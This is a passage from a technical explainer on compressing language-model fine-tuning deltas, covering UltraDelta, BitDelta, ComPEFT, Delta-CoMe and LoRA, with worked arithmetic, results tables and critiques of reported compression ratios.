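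DeltaDQ, whose claimed ratio of 128 doesn't count the positions of the remaining entries, divides each row of a matrix into groups and drops entries at random within each group. It sets the group size by measuring the error in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. This measurement requires sample data, whereas DARE and magnitude pruning need only the weights.

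### UltraDelta

Wang, Ye and colleagues combined random dropping with low-precision values in a method called UltraDelta, which also needs no data. It has three steps.

UltraDelta sets each layer's drop rate according to the variance of its delta entries. It sorts the layers by variance into three groups with equal numbers of parameters. The middle group gets the target drop rate, the low-variance group a slightly higher one and the high-variance group a slightly lower one. With a target of 97% and a step of two percentage points, high-variance layers keep 5% of their entries and low-variance layers keep 1%. On eight image-recognition models with a 97% target, varying the rates this way raised average accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3%, compared with 91.0% for the uncompressed models. This result is better evidence for the method than its theoretical justification, which is that a bell curve with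 a larger variance has more entropy, meaning that its values are harder to predict. Entropy does not measure how much a layer matters to the model's answers.

UltraDelta rounds every delta entry to one of 16 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest, so each value takes 4 bits. On the image models, 4 bits worked almost as well as 8 (90.7% against 90.8%), while 2 bits gave 88.3%. UltraDelta then groups entries with the same rounded value and drops entries at random within each group, which is meant to preserve the shape of the distribution.

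As the paper's equations define it, this grouping has no effect, because every entry in a layer has the same independent chance of survival regardless of its group. The result is statistically the same as applying DARE to rounded values. Keeping an exact share of each group would also make little difference, except for rare extreme values, because a matrix has millions of entries. The equations do not explain the large advantage over DARE that Wang, Ye and colleagues report on thirty other image models, 92.45% against 85.88% without rounding.

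**Scaling down.** DARE divides the surviving entries by 1 − s. UltraDelta also multiplies them by a factor γ, usually between 0.5 and 1, so the final weights are

W = W_base + γ ÷ (1 − s) × (surviving entries)

Setting γ below 1 reduces noise but makes the delta too small on average. The variance becomes γ² × s/(1 − s) times the squared contribution, so γ = 0.7 roughly halves it but also shrinks the expected delta by 30%. UltraDelta uses a smaller γ for deltas with a larger trace norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measures its overall size. Wang, Ye and colleagues chose this rule because it matched what worked on image models, and they describe it as a heuristic. It raised average accuracy on the eight image models from 90.3% to 90.7%.

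They dropped 95% of the delta entries for 7B language models and 97% for 13B language models. The table compares the results with those of DARE and magnitude pruning at the same drop rates.

| Model and test | Full delta | UltraDelta | DARE | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B, GSM8K | 41.55 | 38.76 | 36.62 | 23.65 |
| WizardCoder 7B, HumanEval | 49.40 | 51.80 | 46.20 | 45.70 |
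| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 45.17 | 46.14 | 33.54 | 40.02 |
| WizardMath 13B, GSM8K | 47.31 | 48.45 | 46.70 | 3.11 |
| WizardCoder 13B, HumanEval | 58.50 | 59.10 | 53.90 | 47.60 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 47.00 | 48.59 | 36.29 | 38.25 |

UltraDelta beat the uncompressed fine-tune in five of the six rows. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that compression reduces overfitting, but some of the leads are very small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so WizardCoder 7B's 2.4-point gain means it solved four more problems, and the 13B version's 0.6-point gain means it solved one more.

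The larger gap in the evidence is that the paper gives no scores for the base models, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gain was retained on any of the three tests. This matters most for WizardCoder, whose base model was already trained heavily on code. When Wang, Ye and colleagues used DARE to drop 98.75% of the 7B delta, WizardCoder still scored 40.50 on HumanEval, but much of that score probably comes from the base. The GSM8K results are better evidence that the delta survived, because dropping the same share cut WizardMath's scores by more than half at both sizes.

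### What the ratios of 80 and 133 count

Keeping 5% of the entries at 4 bits each takes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 bits per parameter, a compression ratio of 80. Keeping 3% takes 0.12 bits, a ratio of 133. Wang, Ye and colleagues report these same ratios for their 7B and 13B models, so their ratios count only the bits used for the values.

Storing the positions of the surviving entries takes at least another 0.29 bits per parameter when 5% survive and 0.19 bits when 3% do, by the formula H(p) used for exact deltas. In both cases the positions take more space than the values. Including them brings the totals to 0.49 and 0.31 bits per parameter and lowers the ratios to about 33 and 51.

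Two versions of the paper's abstract suggest that Wang, Ye and colleagues later counted the positions themselves. They claimed a ratio of up to 133 for language models based on Llama 2 in the version posted in May 2025, but only up to 50 in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The ratios for other kinds of model fell as well.

| Model | Entries dropped | Ratio in May 2025 | Ratio with positions counted | Ratio as published |
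|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B fine-tunes | 97% | 133 | 51 | 50 |
| T5-base (a small language model) | 99.5% | 800 | 245 | 224 |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 99% | 400 | 132 | 132 |
| BEiT-3 (images and text) | 90% | 40 | 18 | 18 |

The fourth column combines 4-bit values with the minimum storage needed for their positions. It closely matches three of the four published ratios and is within 10% of the other. The published abstract does not explain the change, but counting positions is the most likely reason.

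Both sets of ratios also exclude the embedding tables, which matter more here than at one bit per parameter. In the example model, the other layers would take only about 0.27 GB at 0.31 bits per parameter, so uncompressed tables would lower the whole file's ratio to about 7. The sender could compress the tables too, or omit them and let the receiver use the base model's tables, at some loss.

### Regenerating the positions from a seed

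When entries are dropped at random, the sender can transmit a short number, called a seed, instead of the positions of the surviving entries. A pseudorandom generator turns the seed into a long sequence that looks random, and the same generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The sender uses this sequence to choose which entries to keep, then sends the seed and the surviving values in order. The receiver runs the same generator with the seed to recover the positions and puts each value in its place. A 64-bit seed is enough for a model of any size.

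With this method, the compressed layers can reach 0.2 and 0.12 bits per parameter, which match the original ratios of 80 and 133. If the embedding tables compressed equally well, the example model's delta would take 0.2 GB at a drop rate of 95% or 0.12 GB at 97%. DARE benefits too. With 16-bit values and a drop rate of 90%, it needs 1.6 bits per parameter with a seed, compared with about 2.1 if the file lists the positions.

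UltraDelta needs a small change before a seed can replace stored positions. As described, it chooses the surviving entries separately for each rounded value, and the receiver doesn't have those values in advance. Since every entry in a layer has the same chance of survival, the sender can instead make one random choice for the whole layer, with statistically identical results. The file then needs only the seed, the surviving values, the scaling factor and each layer's drop rate.

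Magnitude pruning cannot use this shortcut, because the positions it keeps depend on the delta. At a drop rate of 97% with 4-bit values, it needs at least 0.31 bits per parameter if the kept positions have no pattern, while random dropping needs 0.12.

The values could also be compressed further. UltraDelta spaces its 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest entries, so most entries fall into the few levels near zero. If the 16.8 million entries of a matrix followed a bell curve, a code that gives common levels shorter labels would need about 2.5 bits per value instead of 4. At a drop rate of 97%, that would reduce the total to about 0.08 bits per parameter, or 80 MB for the example model, without changing any weights in the restored model.

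## One bit per weight: keeping only the signs

Pruning keeps a few delta entries and uses several bits for each. BitDelta, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps every entry but records only whether it is positive or negative. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then takes 2.1 MB instead of 33.6 MB. The file also holds one scale factor per matrix, which sets how far every weight in that matrix moves up or down.

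### Signs and one scale per matrix

BitDelta replaces each delta matrix Δ with

Δ̂ = α × sign(Δ)

where sign(Δ) is +1 for a positive entry and −1 for any other, and α is the scale factor. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues choose the α that makes the total squared error as small as possible. For a matrix with n entries Δᵢ and signs sᵢ, the error is

E(α) = Σ (Δᵢ − αsᵢ)² = Σ Δᵢ² − 2α Σ |Δᵢ| + nα²

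The middle term contains absolute values because an entry times its own sign is its absolute value. The last term is simple because every sign squared is 1. The slope of E with respect to α is −2 Σ |Δᵢ| + 2nα, which equals zero when

α = Σ |Δᵢ| ÷ n

The best scale is therefore the mean absolute value of the entries. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues had derived the same rule in *XNOR-Net* (2016) for compressing the full weights of image-recognition networks.

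If a delta has two rows and three columns, and its absolute values add up to 24 in units of 0.0001, then α = 24 ÷ 6 = 4 in the same units.

```
delta           signs        restored        error
 3  −1   2      +  −  +       4  −4   4      −1   3  −2
−4   9  −5      −  +  −      −4   4  −4       0   5  −1
```

The squared errors add up to 1 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 25 + 1 = 40, and the squared entries of the original delta add up to 136, so the relative squared error is 40 ÷ 136, or about 29%. Most of the error comes from the 9, whose magnitude is well above average, and the −1, whose magnitude is well below it.

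### How much of the delta the signs preserve

Putting the best α back into E gives a general formula:

relative squared error = 1 − (mean of |Δ|)² ÷ (mean of Δ²)

The error is zero if all entries have the same absolute value, and it grows as their sizes become more uneven. If the entries follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), about 0.8σ, and the mean square is σ². The relative squared error is then

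1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36

*DRIVE* (Vargaftik, Ben Basat and colleagues, 2021) proves a nearly identical result for a method that compresses the updates machines exchange during training. The method first rotates the list of numbers at random, which gives almost any list a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The exact error for a list of d numbers is (1 − 2/π)(1 − 1/d), and the second factor makes no practical difference for a matrix with millions of entries.

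*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) shows that a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve and the list of its signs point in directions about 37 degrees apart. Two unrelated lists of that length are almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the signs preserve most of the original list's direction despite the 36% error.

With α set to the mean absolute value, the restored delta is also about 20% shorter than the original. It equals 64% of the original delta plus an error at right angles to the original, so the first stage applies the fine-tune at roughly two-thirds strength. Multiplying α by π/2, or about 1.57, would restore full strength, but Vargaftik and colleagues show that this raises the relative squared error from 0.36 to 0.57.

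The larger error can still be the better choice. DARE's noise does limited harm because it averages out over thousands of inputs, whereas a delta that is too weak everywhere produces an error that adds up. Shiromani's ρ, which measures how consistently a delta's entries act together, allows a rough comparison. If the right-angled part of the sign error behaves like random noise, the relative damage is

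- 0.13 + 0.23 ÷ ρ with α at the mean absolute value
- 0.57 ÷ ρ with α at full strength

For Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, where ρ is 18.4, these come to about 14% and 3%. The same formula gives 49% damage for DARE at a drop rate of 90%.

**Are real deltas bell-shaped?** In *Location-Aware Cosine Adaptation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), Du, Min and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The delta entries in each matrix closely followed a bell curve, and they found no significant departure from one when they ran a statistical test on the attention layers. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reports the same shape for the weight changes that several adapter methods produce.

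RL deltas are a likely exception, because RL often leaves most stored weights unchanged. Suppose 80% of the entries are zero and the rest follow a bell curve. The formula then gives a relative squared error of 87%. BitDelta also codes every zero as −1, so it would move all the unchanged weights down by α, and errors that all have the same sign are less likely to cancel. Marking which entries changed and storing signs only for those would take 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92 bits per parameter instead of 1, and would reduce the error to 36%.

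### Tuning the scales

In the second stage, called scale distillation, BitDelta freezes the base weights and the signs and trains only the scale factors. It runs the fine-tuned model and the compressed model on the same text and adjusts the scales in all layers together to reduce the squared difference between their logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token.

The text is 800 samples of 128 tokens each, about 100,000 tokens in total, from C4, a dataset of ordinary web pages. BitDelta processes it in 200 steps of four samples. Compressing a 70B model takes roughly ten minutes on six GPUs. Liu and colleagues report that the choice of text matters little, since the aim is to match the fine-tune's outputs rather than to learn from the text. Whoever compresses the model therefore needs to run the fine-tune but doesn't need its training data.

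Llama 2 7B has 224 matrices in its main layers, each with one 16-bit scale factor, so the scale factors take up 448 bytes in total. That is far too little to store new skills. Tuning the scale factors can only change how strongly each matrix's delta applies, for example by raising a scale that the first stage set too low.

In one example, the chat model Zephyr 7B had to write a casual slogan of fewer than ten words about bioenergy, with an advertisement for a company called FlexPower. It wrote a formal 17-word sentence with signs alone, and a catchier ten-word sentence, just over the limit, with tuned scales. GPT-4 graded them 4 and 8 out of 10.

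### Results on Llama 2, Mistral and MPT

Liu and colleagues tested BitDelta on 17 fine-tunes with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, gain retained works out as follows:

- signs alone: (18.27 − 13.57) ÷ (22.74 − 13.57) = 4.70 ÷ 9.17 = 51%
- tuned scales: (20.24 − 13.57) ÷ (22.74 − 13.57) = 6.67 ÷ 9.17 = 73%

The table lists this case and others in which fine-tuning raised the score by more than six points. OpenChat and Dolphin are fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, WizardLM of Llama 2 13B, and Solar of Llama 2 70B.

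| Fine-tune and test | Base | Fine-tune | Signs alone | Tuned scales | Gain retained, signs alone | Gain retained, tuned scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 18.27 | 20.24 | 51% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, GSM8K | 22.74 | 33.13 | 33.36 | 31.92 | 102% | 88% |
| WizardLM 13B, GSM8K | 22.74 | 42.38 | 42.08 | 41.62 | 98% | 96% |
| Dolphin 2.2.1, GSM8K | 37.76 | 54.28 | 50.27 | 52.84 | 76% | 91% |
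| OpenChat 3.5, GSM8K | 37.76 | 68.84 | 57.77 | 57.70 | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 | 44.95 | 34% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 42.60 | 55.93 | 51.27 | 55.23 | 65% | 95% |
| MPT 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 33.37 | 40.22 | 38.96 | 39.87 | 82% | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 | 51.37 | −40% | 82% |
| Solar 70B, TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 62.03 | 59.08 | 62.03 | 83% | 100% |

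With tuned scales, the fine-tunes in the table keep 82% to 100% of their gain on TruthfulQA and 64% to 96% on GSM8K. The individual percentages are rough. For Llama 2 7B Chat, going from 51% to 73% of its GSM8K gain takes only 26 more correct answers out of 1,319 test problems.

OpenChat 3.5 had by far the largest gain on GSM8K, 31 points, and lost 11 of them in compression. Liu and colleagues write that tuning brings GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores to within one or two points of the fine-tune, but OpenChat's GSM8K score, which appears only in their appendix, is a clear exception. Tuning did not improve OpenChat's arithmetic, but it raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following over several turns, from 5.71 to 7.38, compared with 7.74 for the uncompressed model. Web pages contain few worked mathematics problems, which may be why tuning on them helped with conversation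 but not arithmetic.

Llama 2 70B Chat is the other outlier. With signs alone, it scored below both the base and the fine-tune on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HellaSwag. If the delta had only been too weak, the scores would have fallen between those of the two models, so the sign errors themselves must have lowered them, though tuning recovered most of the loss.

A compressed fine-tune should reproduce the losses from fine-tuning as well as the gains, and tuning the scales helps with both. Xwin LM 70B, a chat model, scores 40.33 on GSM8K, well below the 52.69 of its base, Llama 2 70B. With signs alone it scored 50.64, because most of the fine-tune's effect on this test was missing. With tuned scales it scored 40.18, almost the same as the original fine-tune.

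#### Tests that cannot tell success from failure

Like HellaSwag, four other tests in the paper are almost useless for checking whether the delta survived: ARC (school science questions), BBH (assorted reasoning tasks), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B into its Chat version changed each of the five scores by at most about 2.5 points and lowered their average from 60.53 to 59.81.

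GSM8K is also a poor measure of gain retained for some models other than Mistral 7B Instruct. Fine-tuning raised MPT 7B's score by only 1.7 points and left Zephyr 3.4 points below its base. MT-Bench separates chat models from bases, but Liu and colleagues list no MT-Bench scores for the bases, so readers cannot calculate gain retained from their figures. The published scores for Vicuna 13B with a long context window are unusable because most of them repeat other models' scores, evidently through a copying error.

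#### More than one bit

BitDelta can run again on the error left by the first pass. The second pass subtracts the restored delta from the true one, takes the signs of the remainder and adds them with their own scale. If the delta's entries follow a bell curve, this second bit per weight cuts the relative squared error from 36% to about 13%.

Liu and colleagues tried this with up to eight bits on Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. Its TruthfulQA score was 49.97 at one bit and 50.15 at eight, compared with 50.36 for the fine-tune and 38.96 for the base. One bit retained 97% of the fine-tune's gain over the base, so the other seven could add little. On GSM8K, the score fell from 20.17 at one bit to 18.80 at eight, which is closer to the fine-tune's 19.03.

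At one bit per parameter, keeping only the signs also did better than a low-rank approximation of the same size. But all the fine-tunes in these tests date from 2023, and Li and colleagues found that existing delta-compression methods fail on models fine-tuned with much larger datasets.

### A scale for each row or column

A single scale works best when the entries are about equally large throughout a matrix. In the small example above, the first row has a mean absolute value of 2 and the second row 6. Giving each row its own scale lowers the total squared error from 40 to 16, or from 29% to 12% of the sum of the squared entries. One scale per column would lower it only to 37, because the columns' mean absolute values differ less.

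Separate row scales help less in a large matrix whose entries follow a bell curve. If half the rows have entries twice as large as the other half, a single scale gives an error of 43%, and separate row scales reduce it to 36%. They cannot reduce it further because the entries within each row still vary in size. If all rows are alike, separate scales don't reduce the error at all, as Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov acknowledge.

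Their method chooses between rows and columns for each matrix:

1. Run 50 samples of C4 text through the model and record the outputs of the corresponding layer in the fine-tune.
2. Fit one version with row scales and another with column scales, so that each reproduces those outputs as closely as possible. The inputs come from the layers already compressed, which lets the fit correct for earlier errors.
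3. Keep the version with the smaller error on samples held back from the fitting, then move on to the next layer.
4. Tune all the chosen scales together on another 150 samples, so that the whole model matches the fine-tune's final output.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this replaces 224 scales with more than a million, which still adds only 6 MB to the file.

The table gives average scores over five general tests: two versions of ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning.

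| Fine-tune | Uncompressed | One scale per matrix | Row or column scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.26 | 69.95 | 70.23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.34 | 71.05 | 71.71 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.74 | 71.06 | 71.00 |

The extra scales help slightly in two models and make no difference in the third. Even the small lead is hard to attribute to the scales alone, because Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov trained the row and column scales for five passes over the data and the single scales for only one. Three of the five tests were also of little use for judging BitDelta. The tests suit Phi-4-reasoning especially poorly, because its developers trained it to work through long problems and none of the tests measures that. Finer scales take little space and reduce the error in theory, but these results don't show that they preserve more of what fine-tuning added.

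### Earlier variants: GPT-Zip and ComPEFT

Two methods from 2023 had already combined very low precision with pruning. One of them, GPT-Zip, keeps one delta entry in twenty and stores it at two bits. Isik and colleagues tested it on four fine-tunes of OPT 1.3B, an early open model from Meta, using tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of written instructions with examples. They report no loss of performance and, in some cases, better accuracy than the uncompressed model.

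Their best ratio, 52, would shrink a 2.6 GB model to a delta of about 50 MB, or 0.31 bits per parameter. If the surviving entries were scattered at random and used all four two-bit values equally often, the file would need at least 0.39 bits per parameter. So unless the ratio compares the delta with 32-bit weights, the surviving entries were probably somewhat clustered or mostly took one or two of the values.

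ComPEFT, which Yadav, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *ComPEFT*, designed mainly for adapters, is closer to BitDelta. It keeps the signs of the largest entries, sets the rest to zero and multiplies all the signs by one scale. If it keeps a fraction k of the entries, the file needs

H(k) + k bits per entry

where H(k) marks the positions, as for exact deltas, and k pays for one sign bit per surviving entry. At k = 5% this is 0.29 + 0.05 = 0.34 bits. Yadav and colleagues propose Golomb coding, which records the gaps between surviving entries and comes close to this minimum.

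Dropping small entries before taking signs can make the delta more accurate as well as smaller, because plain signs push even the tiniest entries to full size. For a bell-shaped delta with the best possible scale, the trade-off is:

| Entries kept | Bits per entry | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.00 | 36% |
| largest 50% | 1.50 | 19% |
| largest 30% | 1.18 | 28% |
| largest 20% | 0.92 | 38% |
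| largest 5% | 0.34 | 73% |

Keeping the largest 20% takes slightly less than one bit per weight and is almost as accurate as keeping every sign. Below 20%, the error rises quickly.

Yadav and colleagues applied ComPEFT to adapters for the first LLaMA models. Other researchers had trained these adapters on eight instruction datasets with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the base model in four bits. Yadav and colleagues tested the compressed adapters on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

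| Base | Adapter at 16 bits | Compressed adapter | MMLU, original adapter | MMLU, compressed adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 300 MB | 19 MB | 37.88 | 38.42 |
| LLaMA 13B | 470 MB | 24 MB | 46.03 | 47.09 |
| LLaMA 33B | 910 MB | 56 MB | 54.15 | 57.60 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1,490 MB | 58 MB | 59.29 | 63.45 |

The largest compressed adapter takes 0.007 bits per parameter of the 65B model. Most of the saving comes from using an adapter, which was already about a hundredth of the model's size before compression. ComPEFT then shrinks the adapter by a factor of 26.

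Compression seems to have raised the scores by removing much of the adapters' effect, since most of the adapters had lowered the base model's score. This explanation fits the data at least as well as that of Yadav and colleagues, who present the higher scores as evidence that larger models compress better. The eight original 65B adapters scored between 55.34 and 62.72, but after compression all eight scored between 62.95 and 64.61, whichever dataset they were trained on. Meta's own MMLU scores for the unmodified 13B, 33B and 65B bases are 46.9, 57.8 and 63.4, each within 0.2 points of the average for compressed adapters of that size.

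ComPEFT makes this more likely because it sets its scale by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on a small validation set. If an adapter hurts performance on that kind of question, the search tends to pick a small scale, and the smallest available shrinks the delta to about 11% of its original length. BitDelta doesn't have this problem because it is tuned to match the fine-tune's outputs, good or bad.

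The tests on smaller models are more convincing. Yadav and colleagues trained adapters for seven language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, compression cut a LoRA adapter from 33.75 MB to 2.60 MB and left the average score at 89.5. They also compressed (IA)³, a smaller adapter that only rescales some of the model's internal values. It shrank from 1.03 MB to 60 KB, and its average score fell from 89.3 to 88.4.

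ComPEFT also works on full fine-tunes, but with lower compression ratios. On eight small language models, including BERT and T5, it reached ratios of 12 to 19, or 0.8 to 1.3 bits per parameter, about the same as BitDelta. Scores on the same seven tasks changed by less than one point for four of the models. The worst result was for T5-Base, whose score fell from 82.8 to 78.1.

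## Low-rank deltas, after training and by design

Pruning and sign-only storage treat the entries of a delta one at a time. If a pattern runs through the whole matrix, far fewer numbers may be enough to describe it. The matrix below has nine entries, but every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the product of one column and one row reproduces it exactly.

```
2  4  6       2
1  2  3   =   1   ×   1  2  3
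3  6  9       3
```

This matrix has rank 1. A matrix of rank r is the sum of r such products.

### Splitting a delta into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a column and each vᵀ a row, both scaled to length 1. The singular value σ sets the size of each piece, and the pieces run from largest to smallest. Each piece multiplies the component of the layer's input along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. Each pair of u and v is called a singular direction.

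Keeping the first r pieces gives the rank-r matrix with the smallest squared error. Each σ can be multiplied into its column, so for an n by m matrix this takes

r(n + m) numbers instead of nm

A rank-16 approximation of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, stored at 16 bits per number, takes 0.125 bits per parameter of the full matrix. A rank-128 approximation takes 1 bit per parameter, the same as BitDelta's signs.

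A low-rank approximation is more accurate when a few directions hold more of the delta's sum of squares. If the entries were independent draws from a normal distribution, the strongest 128 of the 4,096 directions would hold about 11% of it. The relative squared error would then be 89%, compared with 36% for the sign approximation. To match the sign approximation, those 128 directions would have to hold 64% of the sum of squares.

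### Full fine-tuning spreads over many directions

Liu and colleagues tried ranks 16 and 128 on the delta between Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, with and without further tuning.

| Delta added to Llama 2 7B | Bits per parameter | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0 | 13.57 | 38.96 | not reported |
| rank 16 | 0.125 | 7.13 | 42.57 | 4.73 |
| rank 16, tuned | 0.125 | 5.05 | 42.42 | 4.99 |
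| rank 128 | 1 | 17.82 | 43.90 | 5.68 |
| rank 128, tuned | 1 | 11.83 | 43.32 | 5.85 |
| signs alone | 1 | 18.27 | 41.10 | 6.31 |
| signs, tuned | 1 | 20.24 | 44.95 | 6.47 |
| full delta (Chat model) | 16 | 22.74 | 45.32 | 6.56 |

With the delta reduced to rank 16, the model does worse at arithmetic than the base model alone. The delta's strongest directions alone changed the model's behaviour without improving its arithmetic, and tuning made this worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that deltas from full fine-tuning are fairly high-rank, and they draw the same conclusion from the singular values of the delta between Llama 2 7B and the chat model Vicuna 7B.

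Before tuning, the rank-128 approximation scores within half a point of the signs on GSM8K and above them on TruthfulQA, but well below them on MT-Bench. A delta without any pattern would probably have done far worse at that rank, so this one does have stronger and weaker directions. But too much of it lies in the weaker ones for a low rank to be enough.

### Delta-CoMe: more bits for the stronger directions

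A low-rank approximation stores some directions at 16 bits per number and discards the rest. Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, instead reduce the precision gradually:

1. Decompose each delta matrix with SVD.
2. Store the two strongest directions at 8 bits per number.
3. Store the next 32 at 3 bits.
4. Store as many of the following directions as the budget allows at 2 bits, and discard the remainder.

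Delta-CoMe does the rounding with GPTQ, a standard method that runs sample inputs through each layer and rounds the weights to keep the layer's output close to the original. It rounds the v vectors first, then rounds the u vectors using the inputs that the rounded v vectors produce. This process needs sample text but no training.

The budget is one bit per parameter, the same as BitDelta's. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each direction has 8,192 numbers, so the budget is enough for 2,048 directions at 1 bit or 128 at 16 bits. Delta-CoMe stores the first 2 directions at 8 bits and the next 32 at 3 bits, which together take as much space as 112 directions at 1 bit. That leaves room for 968 more at 2 bits.

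Ping and colleagues compared this recipe with others of the same size on WizardMath 7B, which scores 55.2 on GSM8K before compression.

| Bits per number | Directions kept in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 682 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 8, then 3 | 679 | 53.1 |
| 8, then 3, then 2 | 1,002 | 53.6 |

*Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey of related methods, describes deltas as having a few dominant singular values, with the rest decaying rapidly. These scores suggest a slower decay. Most of the improvement comes from keeping several hundred directions at low precision, and using extra bits for the strongest ones adds less than two points.

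The next table gives the gain retained on mathematics and programming tests, calculated from Ping and colleagues' published scores. MATH consists of competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K, and MBPP consists of short Python tasks. All three compressed versions use one bit per parameter.

| Fine-tune and test | Base | Fine-tune | Low-rank | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
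| WizardMath 7B, GSM8K | 11.0 | 55.2 | 73% | 78% | 96% |
| WizardMath 7B, MATH | 2.9 | 10.9 | 64% | 71% | 93% |
| Magicoder 7B, HumanEval | 38.4 | 70.7 | 57% | 59% | 89% |
| Magicoder 7B, MBPP | 47.6 | 69.2 | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| WizardMath 13B, GSM8K | 17.8 | 63.9 | 79% | 80% | 89% |
| WizardMath 13B, MATH | 3.9 | 14.0 | 54% | 66% | 88% |
| WizardCoder 13B, HumanEval | 43.3 | 60.4 | 57% | 50% | 85% |
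| WizardCoder 13B, MBPP | 49.0 | 66.9 | 100% | 85% | 102% |
| OpenChat 3.5, GSM8K | 52.2 | 77.1 | −7% | 73% | 91% |
| OpenChat 3.5, HumanEval | 28.7 | 73.2 | 53% | 59% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 44.8 | 78.5 | 70% | 68% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, HumanEval | 33.5 | 61.6 | 46% | 80% | 96% |

Delta-CoMe does best in every row. Its weakest result is OpenChat on HumanEval, where the score falls by 13 points. The GSM8K result for WizardMath 7B is slightly inflated, because Ping and colleagues chose the recipe from 13 candidates by their GSM8K scores. The other rows don't have this problem.

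Plain low-rank approximation does better here than it did on Llama 2 7B Chat. It keeps 73% of WizardMath 7B's gain on GSM8K, not far behind BitDelta, but leaves OpenChat scoring below its base model on the same test. How well 128 directions capture a delta therefore varies between fine-tunes. D-QRELO, the later method from Li and colleagues, also combines the two approaches by adding a low-rank part to a one-bit delta.

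The real files are again larger than one bit per weight would give. Ping and colleagues measured about 1.3 GB of memory for each additional fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, a tenth of the full model. One bit per weight plus uncompressed embedding tables would account for almost exactly that.

### LoRA: a delta that is small from the start

LoRA avoids the decomposition by never creating a full delta. It freezes an n by m weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices:

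W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B is n × r, A is r × m, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the adapter. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base. The adapter has r(n + m) trained numbers per matrix, as many as a rank-r approximation stores.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers with seven large matrices each, or 196 in total. The adapter had about 2.5 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. At 16 bits each, these take 5 MB and 162 MB, or 0.005 and 0.17 bits per model parameter.

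Ping and colleagues tested whether it is better to train a small delta or compress a large one. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 7B model on 395,000 mathematics examples, and separately on 186,000 programming examples. They then trained LoRA adapters on the same data. At rank 128, the adapters were about as large as the compressed deltas.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
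| Base | 11.0 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.4 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 58.3 | 11.4 | 17.6 | 31.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, then low-rank | 54.8 | 5.5 | 26.2 | 42.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, then BitDelta | 47.8 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 41.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, then Delta-CoMe | 65.1 | 18.0 | 39.6 | 44.9 |

Delta-CoMe beat LoRA on all four tests, by a wide margin in programming, but the comparison may be unfair to LoRA. Ping and colleagues used a single peak learning rate and set α to 16. Under the usual formula, α divided by rank, that multiplies the adapter by 16/128, or 0.125. Kulkarni and colleagues set α to twice the rank, so their multiplier is 2. With the smaller multiplier and no search over learning rates, Ping and colleagues' LoRA adapter may have learned too slowly.

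### LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

Even at rank 1, the size of a LoRA adapter grows with the width of the model. LoRA-XS, which Bałazy and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this dependence by using directions that the base model already contains. It applies SVD to the base weight matrix, rather than to a delta, and keeps the r strongest directions as U, Σ and V. It then freezes them and trains only a small r by r matrix R:

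W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

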